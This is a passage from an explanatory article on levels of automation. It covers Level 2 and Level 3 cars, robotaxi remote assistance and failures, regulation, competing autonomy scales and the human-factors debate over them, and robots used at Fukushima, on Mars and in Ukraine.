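| Eyes | May leave the road until the car issues a request | Must stay on the road |

The Level 3 feature let the driver do something else, but only in a traffic jam, while the Level 2 feature was useful for much more of an ordinary trip. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) puts the price of these Level 3 systems at €6,000 to €7,000 and says they switched off regularly. Level 3 cars need extra sensors and backup systems because nobody is watching the road, and their makers take on liability while the feature is driving. The trade site FleetPoint estimates in *BMW and Mercedes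 are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* that developing a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 one.

BMW blamed its trouble with Level 3 driving on weak demand and is still developing the technology, Padeanu reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Mercedes had similar trouble with its system, Drive Pilot. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. The supplier of its laser sensors later went bankrupt.

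China was moving in the other direction at the end of 2026, though from a very small base:

| Maker | Where | Top speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | Germany; California and Nevada | 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph in the US | Left off the updated S-Class |
| BMW | Germany | 60 km/h | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| Stellantis | – | – | Shelved in 2025 |
| Changan | Designated expressways in Chongqing | 50 km/h | Conditional approval, December 2025 |
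| Arcfox | Three routes in Beijing | 80 km/h | Conditional approval, December 2025 |
| Volkswagen | Hefei | – | Permit for road tests only |
| BYD | China | 120 km/h | Permit for road tests only |

The two approvals, described in UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, were China's first. The industry ministry was working on a second batch in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, and Volkswagen hoped to deliver its first Level 3 cars there in the second half of 2027. BYD's permit to test at 120 kilometers per hour, reported in TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), covers speeds at which Level 3 would be useful beyond traffic jams, but it is not evidence that the car can drive safely at 120.

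Carmakers focused on systems they call "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". Mercedes uses the second name for the system that replaced Drive Pilot. SAE International had rejected such labels. Chinese companies went further and advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9" systems, and nobody had to verify these claims. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) predicts that a new mandatory standard for these driver-assistance systems will end the practice.

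The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then pay less attention to the road, while others distrust the features and turn them off. A label such as "L2.9" seems likely to make drivers mistake assistance for self-driving, since it suggests that they have little left to supervise.

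### Driverless taxis and the people who help them

Taxi companies largely skipped Level 3. Their customers do not need to own the car or take it everywhere, so a Level 4 service can be useful even if it covers only part of one city. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency report cited by AFP in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (The Korea Herald).

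According to Safe Self Drive's consumer guide *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven more than 127 million miles without anyone in the driver's seat, and Baidu's Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless taxis across 15 Chinese cities.

These cars have remote assistants, and the best-known figures on how often the cars need help come from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex city traffic. The company also said that a car requested help about every four or five miles. Vogt added that the cars resolved many of these requests themselves before a person looked at them.

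Those numbers are consistent with the car's Level 4 classification, even if they sound high, because SAE International does not count remote advice as driving. The level therefore does not indicate how many assistants the company has to employ. Companies are also hard to compare, because one might count every request and another only those that a person answered.

Cruise also had an accident that exposed a weakness in the idea of a minimal risk condition. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a stable, stopped state, but this car should have stayed where it was because the pedestrian was under it, which its software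 did not detect. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

Stopping safely is harder still when many cars do it together. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. Some of them blocked traffic. A Level 4 car should stop when it cannot continue, as each of these did, but so many stopped cars caused a problem that one would not have.

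Waymo had a larger version of this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But so many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company temporarily suspended its service and said it would update the software to handle power cuts more decisively.

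If a company has 300 taxis, each needs help once every 30 minutes, and an assistant takes half a minute to answer, then five assistants are busy on average. Ten on duty should be plenty.

If a power cut made every taxi ask for help after every three minutes of driving, ten assistants answering a combined 20 requests a minute could respond to each of the 300 taxis only once every 15 minutes. Each taxi would drive for three of those minutes and wait for the other 12, so about 240 taxis would be stationary at any moment, even though none of them had a fault.

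Hiring more assistants would help, but a company would have to pay them to sit idle on ordinary days. Having the cars ask fewer questions is probably better, provided they can do without the answers. Either way, a city that wants to know how a fleet will behave in an emergency needs information about the whole service, but SAE's levels classify one driving feature at a time.

### What the rules say about levels

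On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, and they will recognize each other's approvals. In a second vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. An official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

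The UN rules sort features by whether they need a person to take over. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a feature in class ADSF-1 needs a "fallback user" and one in class ADSF-2 does not. Unlike SAE's levels, the rules also require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain.

Other regulators use the levels to different degrees:

| Rules | Terms | Nearest SAE levels |
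|---|---|---|
| UN, 2026 | ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 | 3; 4 and 5 |
| EU, 2019 | "Automated" and "fully automated" vehicles | 3; 4 and 5 |
| US crash-reporting order, 2021 | Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems | 2; 3 to 5 |
| China, 2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 | 3; 4 |

The EU's general vehicle safety regulation of 2019 defines an automated vehicle as one that can drive for certain periods without continuous supervision but may still need a driver to intervene. It defines a fully automated vehicle as one that needs no supervision. The definitions use no numbers, and readers can understand them without knowing the SAE scale.

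The US federal crash-reporting order names Level 2 but groups Levels 3 to 5 together. This grouping suits an agency that wants to know whether a person or a computer was supposed to be driving at the time of a crash, but it does not specify how safe the computer has to be. The NTSB complained in 2019 that federal advice on automated driving was voluntary and vague. At the time, only 16 companies had submitted safety reports, while 62 had permits to test in California. The US vote for the UN rules in 2026 does not by itself close this gap, because countries in the 1998 agreement still have to write the rules into their own law.

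China uses the levels most directly. Its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks, but not automated parking, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. Manufacturers must also explain the vehicle's level, its limits and the user's responsibilities in manuals, on websites and on in-vehicle displays, according to Anadolu's *China introduces 1st mandatory safety standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is a sensible way to use the levels because users are also told what the driver has to do.

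A level number needs an explanation because drivers cannot tell from the number alone whether they may take their hands off the wheel. S&P Global notes that China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, while the United States never formally prohibited it.

The UN rules also require the car to bring itself to a safe and controlled stop if the fallback user of an ADSF-1 feature does not respond. SAE International would still call such a feature Level 3 if its maker relied on the user for the fallback, but the German group of 2012 would have called it full automation. Inagaki and Sheridan had wanted the system to be able to act when the driver did not, as the UN rules will require.

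## Why the scales run from human control to full autonomy

Different groups, with different purposes, wrote the scales for undersea robots, cars, surgical robots and medical software. Yet each starts with a person doing most or all of the work and ends with a machine doing most or all of it. The scales are much more alike at the two ends than in the steps between.

### Four scales side by side

The table sorts levels by who carries out the task, who decides what to do, who watches for problems, and who takes over when something goes wrong. It covers Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels from 1978, SAE International's levels for cars, Yang and colleagues' levels for medical robots, and the American Medical Association's classes for medical software. A dash means the scale has no level for that arrangement.

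| Acts | Decides | Watches | Takes over | 1978 | Cars | Surgery | Medical software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human | Not needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Human | Human, with the computer's help | Human | Not needed | 2, 3 | – | – | Assistive, augmentative |
| Human | Computer proposes, human approves | Human | Not needed | 4 | – | – | Autonomous I |
| Both | Mostly human | Human | Human | – | 1, 2 | 1 | – |
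| Machine | Human | Human | Human | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| Machine | Machine proposes, human approves | Human | Human | 5 | – | 3 | – |
| Machine | Machine | Human | Human | 6 | – | 4 | Autonomous II, III |
| Machine | Machine | Machine | Human | – | 3 | – | – |
| Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | 7 to 10 | 4, 5 | 5 | – |

No row has a level from every scale, and some placements are approximate. The 1978 levels do not specify who watches for failures or takes over, so their placement depends only on who decides and who acts. Level 1 of the 1978 scale appears twice because the human makes the decision but may let a computer carry it out. The scales also rate different things. The 1978 scale rates a single decision, the car scale rates a driving feature, the surgical scale rates a robot, and the medical software scale rates a service that a doctor bills for.

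Level 3 means something different on each scale. A Level 3 surgical robot proposes a plan and a person approves it. A Level 3 car drives without supervision, and a person takes over when it issues a request. The surgeon therefore works mainly before the robot starts and needs enough information to judge the plan. The driver steps in after the car has run into difficulty and needs enough warning to find out what is happening on the road. At Level 3 of the 1978 scale, the computer only recommends an option. At Level III of the medical association's autonomous class, the software starts a treatment and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

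Yang and colleagues add that a Level 3 robot can work without close oversight, but they do not specify who should notice if the approved plan stops fitting. One of their own examples, the self-adjusting prosthetic leg, fits the definition poorly because it works without the wearer's attention and gives the wearer no chance to approve anything. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) warns that reusing a scale in a new setting can cause confusion because its levels may not clearly apply there.

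### Remote control as a starting point

The scales may start at human control because they grew out of work on remotely controlled machines. Sheridan and Verplank were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and surgical robots also began as machines that a surgeon steers from a console. An engineer who adds automation to such a machine naturally counts remote control as zero autonomy.

This explains less than it seems to. Luckcuck points out that the 1978 levels are worded fairly neutrally, and nothing in them requires the person to be far away. The idea of dividing work between people and machines is also older than the undersea project. Psychologists usually trace it to Paul Fitts's 1951 report on air traffic control, which compared what humans and machines do well.

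Even the surgical scale does not depend on the distance between the operator and the machine. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at Level 0, along with prosthetic devices that simply follow their user's commands. A person wearing an artificial hand is not controlling it remotely in any useful sense, but in both cases a human directs every movement.

The levels for cars came from a German list of 2012, whose lowest level is ordinary driving by a person. In the SAE standard, remote control is only one way to drive a Level 0 car, and a remote person can also have a role at every other level.

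The phrase "from remote control to full autonomy" suits most surgical robots and uncrewed vehicles, because somebody has to operate them from outside if they cannot operate themselves. It is misleading for cars, because Level 0 means that a human does the driving, whether from inside the car or remotely. It is wrong for medical software, which gives advice at the low end of its scale.

### A task shared by two parties

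A better explanation is that the scales' endpoints follow logically when a human and a machine share a task, since either could do all of it.

Suppose a job has the four parts in the table (acting, deciding, watching and taking over) and each part belongs entirely to the human or to the machine. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible arrangements:

| Parts the machine does | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
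| Number of arrangements | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

People who accept the four parts must agree on the ends of the scale, where either the human or the machine does everything. They can easily disagree about the middle. For example, it isn't obvious whether a machine that decides and acts while a person watches is more autonomous than one that watches and acts while a person decides.

A scale that hands over four parts of a task one at a time can do so in 24 orders. On the car scale, the system watches the road from Level 3 and also takes over when something goes wrong from Level 4. On the surgical scale, the system makes medical decisions from Level 4, but a doctor keeps watching until Level 5. Each order suits its field, because a surgeon can usually stop to consider a plan, while a driver could not approve every small steering movement.

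A scale can follow this logic without including both extremes. The medical association's classes leave out a doctor working alone because they cover services in which software does part of the work. Even in their highest class, a doctor can still overrule the software.

The meaning of full autonomy also depends on where the task begins and ends. At Level 10 of the 1978 scale, the computer decides whether to do the job. A Level 5 car never does this, because choosing a destination and deciding when to travel are not part of the driving task. SAE International argues that even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, because they follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

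Full autonomy is easy when the task is small enough. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), give the example of a thermostat, which keeps a house warm without help but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They conclude that no machine or person is autonomous in every task and situation.

Stayton and Stilgoe, in Technology and Society, object to Level 5 on similar grounds, arguing that a car able to navigate Phoenix would be unable to cope with Rome or New Delhi, and that a category for unconditional driving makes no sense. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that he was not sure Level 5 would ever arrive. These are good reasons not to treat Level 5 as a forecast, but a scale can include a level that nobody reaches. The SAE definition also requires less than unconditional driving, since a Level 5 car only has to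 match a typical driver in its own region.

### Who answers for the result

The law also helps explain why the scales run from human control to full autonomy. SAE International's stated purposes for its levels include clarifying the driver's role and settling which vehicles a law or regulation covers. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 began as a German legal question about whether drivers could look away. In surgery, Yang and colleagues write that the treating physician is still largely in control at Levels 1 to 4, so the question of whether a machine is practicing medicine becomes unavoidable at Level 5.

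The need to assign responsibility explains some of the boundaries between levels well, but not why there are so many levels. A legislator who only wanted to know whether the person must pay attention would need just two categories. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from the MIT AgeLab, proposes something similar, replacing the car levels with "driving" and "riding".

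A machine at the top of a scale is still not responsible for what it does. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people answer for consequences and decide how much authority a machine gets. When a car drives itself, responsibility may pass from its driver to its manufacturer, but not to the car.

A level can also give a misleading picture of who is at fault. In March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. The car's Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which meant the driver was responsible for watching the road. Tesla denied responsibility, saying that Huang knew the system was imperfect and must not have been watching.

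Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that a manufacturer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew that leaving out a precaution tended to cause accidents of that kind. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine well for long, so Canellas and Haga consider crashes caused by lapses in monitoring foreseeable. Their argument is about what courts should conclude, and it does not show that any particular driver was blameless. But it does show why a table that assigns monitoring to the human cannot settle who is liable, since a designer who gives people a job they are bad at may share the blame when they fail.

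The best explanation for the two ends of the scales is therefore that a human and a machine can share a task, with the human doing all of it at one extreme and the machine doing all of it at the other. The history of remote control explains how people describe the low end in surgery and uncrewed vehicles, and the need to assign responsibility explains several of the boundaries between levels.

### Is one line enough?

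The fact that a task has two extremes does not mean that everything between them belongs on a single line. Bradshaw and colleagues took up this question a year after the Defense Science Board had advised the US military to abandon levels. They argued that "autonomy" covers two separate qualities. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Combining them gives four cases:

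| | Little freedom | A lot of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | The machine is a burden on its operators | People trust the machine too much |
| **High ability** | People make too little use of the machine | The machine can work well, but people may not understand it |

NASA's early Mars rovers had abilities they seldom used, because a failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers controlled the rovers in detail instead. Uber's test car in Tempe was free to drive at night on a public road, although its software could not cope with a person crossing outside a crosswalk. A single autonomy score might rate the rovers and the car similarly, even though engineers could safely give the rovers more freedom, while the car needed either better software or less freedom.

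Even when a machine has high ability and a lot of freedom, a person working with it still has to know what it is doing, why, and when it will finish. Bradshaw and colleagues call a machine that does not communicate this "strong silent automation", a term from their coauthor David Woods.

They also make seven objections to levels. Levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, are not always in a clear order, and leave out the context of the task. Levels also encourage people to think of work as a sequence when much of it happens at once. They omit teamwork, don't adequately reflect what people need from a machine, and give designers too little guidance.

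The objection about order is the strongest, since 14 of the 16 arrangements above lie between the ends and many of them cannot be ranked. SAE International accepts part of this objection by calling its levels names rather than ranks. The objection about guidance applies only when somebody uses levels to design a machine. SAE International states in its standard that the document is not a specification, but readers sometimes treat it as one.

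Several of the seven "myths" in the paper's title concern the top of the scale. One is that a fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people, and another is that a machine simply replaces the person who used to do the job. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a US Navy program that began with the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. They argue that a colleague who does every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone is a serious problem on a busy team, though they allow exceptions, such as some factory jobs. The last myth, according to a University of Colorado summary of the paper, is that full autonomy is always desirable.

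### The 2018 debate

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the same question. It opened with an article by David Kaber, who had helped write the ten-level table of the 1990s, followed by replies from other researchers. Kaber acknowledged that levels have many weaknesses. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his list included the criticisms that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question.

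To remedy this, he wanted each level to come with a description of how it affects people's performance, workload and awareness, in normal operation and when something goes wrong. This would let designers look up a level's likely effects. As an example, he rewrote the SAE levels and gave the human more to do at Level 3, particularly in navigating and monitoring.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that the data for such a table did not exist and probably never would. From the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and their colleagues, they picked out the four whose participants were not students. In those four, the correlations between more automation and better normal performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, an average of about 0.05. The average across all the studies that measured normal performance was +0.51.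 Only one of the four measured how well people took over, and it found no effect.

This is a good reason to doubt that the laboratory results apply to pilots or air traffic controllers, but it does not show that levels make no difference to them. The meta-analysis ranked results by statistical significance, so a zero can mean an experiment was too small to detect an effect. Four experiments with such different results do not support a firm conclusion either way.

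Jamieson and Skraaning also described several airlines that had told their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy of levels. But pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and these do not form a single order. The airlines dropped the rigid levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

An oil industry group working on automated drilling had a similar experience, discussing levels over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but levels are supposed to help designers like the ones in that room.

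Kaber's strongest defense was that designers have to use something, and researchers should not discard levels before they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that keeping a poor tool discourages people from looking for a better one. In their work on ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, for example, levels had not helped them decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all, or whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it.

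Other replies were less hostile. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns with a model based on degrees of automation, if they simplified parts of it and elaborated others. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treated the level of automation as one of several choices a designer makes.

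Thomas Sheridan, whose levels had started the discussion, doubted that dividing work between humans and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. According to Canellas and Haga, he also wrote that he never intended the levels as a prescription for design.

### Coactive design

John Lee, another contributor to the debate, distinguished between "who does what" and "how to work together". Levels of autonomy describe only the first. Canellas and Haga illustrate the problem with a two-person team. Your teammate has all the instructions for an assignment. You know only that your teammate may stop at any moment, that you will then have to finish immediately, and that any failure will be your fault. The division of work is clear, but the team will probably do badly.

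Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that earlier methods of designing human-machine teams all relied on levels of autonomy to decide who should get each task. In coactive design, the designer starts by planning how the human and the machine will work together and depend on each other. For each part of the job, the designer works out what each of them can do, what help each needs, and what information has to pass between them.

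The suturing robot STAR shows what such a plan might contain:

| Situation | What the operator needs from the robot | What the robot needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the stitches | Two workable plans to compare | A choice between them |
| Tissue moves more than 3 millimeters | A prompt | An instruction to make a new plan |
| Robot misses a stitch | A clear view and a way to move the tool | Somebody to notice the miss and repeat the stitch |

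As the last row shows, the robot does not alert the operator to a missed stitch. An alarm would make the operator's job easier and the operation safer, but it would not change the robot's level, because a person would still choose the plan and correct the mistakes. A team that used levels to measure its progress would therefore have no reason to add the alarm.

Coactive design takes more work than choosing a level. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) notes that it requires data on what the human and the machine can do and on how the work will proceed, which a designer may not have at the start. It also produces no number that a regulator could put into a law or a buyer could use to compare two robots. Later researchers have tried to make the results easier to share. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe "team design patterns", diagrams of the roles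 and coordination within a team.

Kaber proposed combining the methods. Designers would first use levels to find workable ways of dividing the job and predict how each would turn out, then use coactive design to work out the details and improve them with prototypes. This order makes sense for dividing the job, since designers need a rough idea of who does what before they can plan how human and machine will cooperate. The predictions are harder to justify, because they depend on the same laboratory results that Jamieson and Skraaning had questioned.

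## Robots in disasters, space and war, 2011 to 2026

A remote operator needs a good link to the robot, and a robot working alone must be able to interpret its surroundings. Either requirement may be impossible to meet in a wrecked reactor, on Mars or near a front line. Since 2011, engineers have tried both improving the link and having robots do more without it.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and caused three meltdowns. Parts of the plant were too radioactive for people to work in safely, so military-grade robots went in to inspect the damage and measure radiation. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes how plant workers drove the robots after only brief training. They often worked for many hours in hazmat suits, with radiation alarms going off.

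The robots had some autonomous functions, but the workers used only remote control because the nuclear industry did not trust the software. This caution was understandable, since nobody could walk in and free a stuck robot. Chiou and colleagues add that disaster sites are unstructured and keep changing, and that the work calls for human judgment, such as deciding whether a victim is alive. But remote control could also fail. In October 2011, a Japanese robot called Quince lost contact with its operators after its communication cable was damaged, and they had to leave it inside a reactor building.

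Chiou and colleagues wanted to let a robot change its level of autonomy during a task. Operators could steer with a joypad or click a point on a map and let the robot drive there. Those who could switch between the two did better than those who could only use the joypad. The team then let software switch as well, whenever it calculated that the robot was making poor progress. In a simulation, this improved the driving, reduced the operators' workload and helped them with a second task, rotating three-dimensional shapes in their heads.

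With a real robot, however, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. A tired worker at Fukushima might have welcomed a robot that could drive itself down a corridor for a minute, but not one that took control at the wrong moment.

### Two robot competitions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, responded to Fukushima with the DARPA Robotics Challenge. In the June 2015 final, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. When a robot was indoors, DARPA deliberately degraded the link to its operators, cutting their main video feed for up to 30 seconds at a time. During these cuts they had only 9,600 bits per second, about a third of what the undersea sound channel of the 1970s could carry.

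Operators typically marked an object, such as the valve, in a three-dimensional picture of the robot's surroundings, and software worked out how to move the arm. This was supervisory control, much like the nut program of 1979. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and the team from the South Korean university KAIST won by finishing in under 45 minutes. But IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* notes that only one of the top-scoring robots got through without a fall or a restart.

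The tasks were also easier than DARPA had planned. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, only one of the eight tasks announced in 2012 stayed the same, and teams could put their robot in its vehicle before the clock started. Defense One (2015) reported that DARPA spent around $95 million staging the events, hoping to advance autonomy in robots as its 2004 and 2005 desert races had in cars. The final showed that people could guide a robot despite short interruptions in the link, at least when they knew roughly what it would have to do.

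The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, made the interruptions much longer, because concrete, earth and rock block radio signals even without jamming. Defense News' *The trouble when military robots go underground* (2020) describes a round in the basement levels of an unfinished nuclear plant in Washington state, where teams of robots looked for up to 20 objects, such as phones, backpacks and heated mannequins. To score, a robot had to report an object's position to within 5 meters, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA SubT Challenge*. One person per team could take remote control, but the robots mostly navigated on their own.

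Teams both improved the radio link and prepared to work without it. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some wheeled robots served as mobile radio relays. Other robots explored out of contact by heading for the edge of the area they had mapped, and some shared their plans whenever they came back into range. The largest team had 12 robots, far too many for one person to steer.

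In the final, a team called CERBERUS and one from the Australian research agency CSIRO each found 23 of the 40 objects in an hour, and CERBERUS won on a tiebreaker. This was impressive in a place new to the robots, but missing 17 objects would matter in a real rescue.

The military was interested in tunnels for combat as well as rescue. In October 2019, US soldiers cornered Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in a tunnel in Syria. President Trump said they had a robot ready because al-Baghdadi was wearing a suicide vest, but events moved too fast for them to use it.

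### Rovers on Mars

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, and no relay can remove this delay. If a driver on Earth saw a rock in a picture from the rover and immediately sent a command to stop, the command would arrive up to 44 minutes after the rover took the picture.

Engineers therefore send the rover a batch of commands, usually for a whole Martian day, and learn the results later. They can plan the route from earlier pictures, or choose a destination and let the rover look for hazards and steer around them.

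The rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does much of its own driving. Verma and colleagues, who worked on its software, reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that its navigation system had checked 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometers the rover drove in its first Martian year. The system on Opportunity, an earlier rover, checked 2.4 kilometers in 14 years. People on Earth still decide where Perseverance should go and which rocks are worth studying.

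A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions when its next step is uncertain, but stopping is not always safe. Oberacker and colleagues recall that the rover Spirit got stuck on a slope, facing a direction that proved fatal in the Martian winter. They use this example to argue for sending several robots, so that one failure need not end the mission.

### One operator and several robots

MOSAIC, the system that Oberacker and colleagues built, lets one operator supervise a team of robots and change each robot's level of autonomy during the mission. It has three levels:

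- **Mission level:** The robots choose objectives from a shared list and tell each other what they plan to do next. The operator can add objectives or change their priority.
- **Task level:** A robot works out how to complete its objective, and the operator can redirect it, for example by sending it to a particular spot.
- **Driver level:** The operator steers the robot or moves its arm directly, although software may still prevent collisions.

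The team tested MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry in February 2025 as practice for prospecting on the Moon. The site was about 60 by 40 meters, with snow, wet soil and steep edges. The operator could not see it directly. The robots had 40 minutes to map the area, find rocks and patches of colored sand, and examine them with scientific instruments.

The team planned to use five robots. But Dodo, the only one that could recognize rocks by itself, suffered water damage in the first two days of testing, so the operator had to pick out the targets manually. Spot then had a software and networking fault that kept it from working on its own at the start. The operator used it as a mobile camera to help guide another robot, Donkey, through its first measurements.

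The remaining four robots spent quite different amounts of time under manual control:

| Robot | Main job | Time under manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Dilly | Exploring | 0.1% |
| Husky | Measuring | 4.3% |
| Donkey | Measuring | 12.4% |
| Spot | Exploring | 17.0% |
| Average | | 8.45% |

Donkey needed help mostly with fine positioning before a measurement. It succeeded in all five measurements on the ground but only three of five on rocks, and Husky succeeded in six of seven on the ground. Together they succeeded in 14 of 17, or 82 percent. The team identified 18 of the 32 targets in the quarry.

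Oberacker and colleagues report that the robots were 86 percent autonomous. They calculated this from the time that the robots worked or planned by themselves and the time that the operator spent steering or troubleshooting them:

Autonomy ratio = autonomous time ÷ (autonomous time + operator's time)

Yet the operator was busy for 78 percent of the mission, with 31 percent spent steering, 27 percent monitoring and 20 percent troubleshooting. That workload would put the system near the bottom of the human-independence axis in ALFUS, the military framework of 2007. Each robot needed manual control for only 8.45 percent of the time on average, but one person was looking after four of them. Steering four robots at that rate takes about a third of the operator's time, and steering ten would take about 85 percent.

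The team hopes to run about ten robots with two or three operators, one of whom might only steer. Even in the quarry, the "single operator" had help from scientists at another workstation, who chose exactly where each instrument should point.

The test is better evidence about how robots can share an operator's attention than about how they cope with losing contact, because they had a working Wi-Fi connection and a central station managed the list of objectives. The team still lists operating through long communication blackouts, which robots on the Moon might face, as future work.

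### Jamming in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have jammed each other's radio links. A pilot typically steers a small attack drone all the way to its target while watching through its camera, so a drone that loses its signal usually crashes.

One solution is onboard guidance, in which the pilot chooses the target and software flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters (Breaking Defense, 2025). The software also helps when the pilot is tired, frightened or poorly trained. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, the software raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

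CSIS based its report on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies that make such systems, so these figures may overstate the improvement. A large improvement is still plausible, because the software takes over where remote control is most likely to fail. But only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that even drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

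Fiber-optic drones are immune to radio jamming without any added autonomy. A thin cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so the pilot stays in control throughout the flight. Arms Control Wonk's *ON 'FIRMS' Ground* dates their arrival to the summer of 2024, and the think tank CEPA describes a surge in their use that fall. By April 2026, some had cables as long as 50 kilometers, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), and Hezbollah had begun using them in the Middle East.

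The same problem led designers to give some drones more autonomy and others a better form of remote control. People chose the targets in both cases. CSIS reported that Ukraine's forces left decisions to attack to humans, who could also override the software, but wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated the machines remotely.

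Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, describe two Russian soldiers who surrendered to ground robots and drones in the summer of 2025, with no Ukrainian soldier in sight and the pilot miles away. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, told them that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. But the Ukrainian unit's parent corps said a single armed robot had held off a Russian advance for 45 days.

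The US military has been testing more autonomous ground vehicles. In October 2026, four of them searched an area of rolling terrain in Kentucky after an operator received a tip about a simulated enemy. One went ahead to scout while the others waited and later moved up to support it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles did all the driving and detecting, but that a human had to approve any shot. Simulated targets cannot show how the vehicles would cope with an enemy trying to deceive or disable them.

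### Evacuating the wounded

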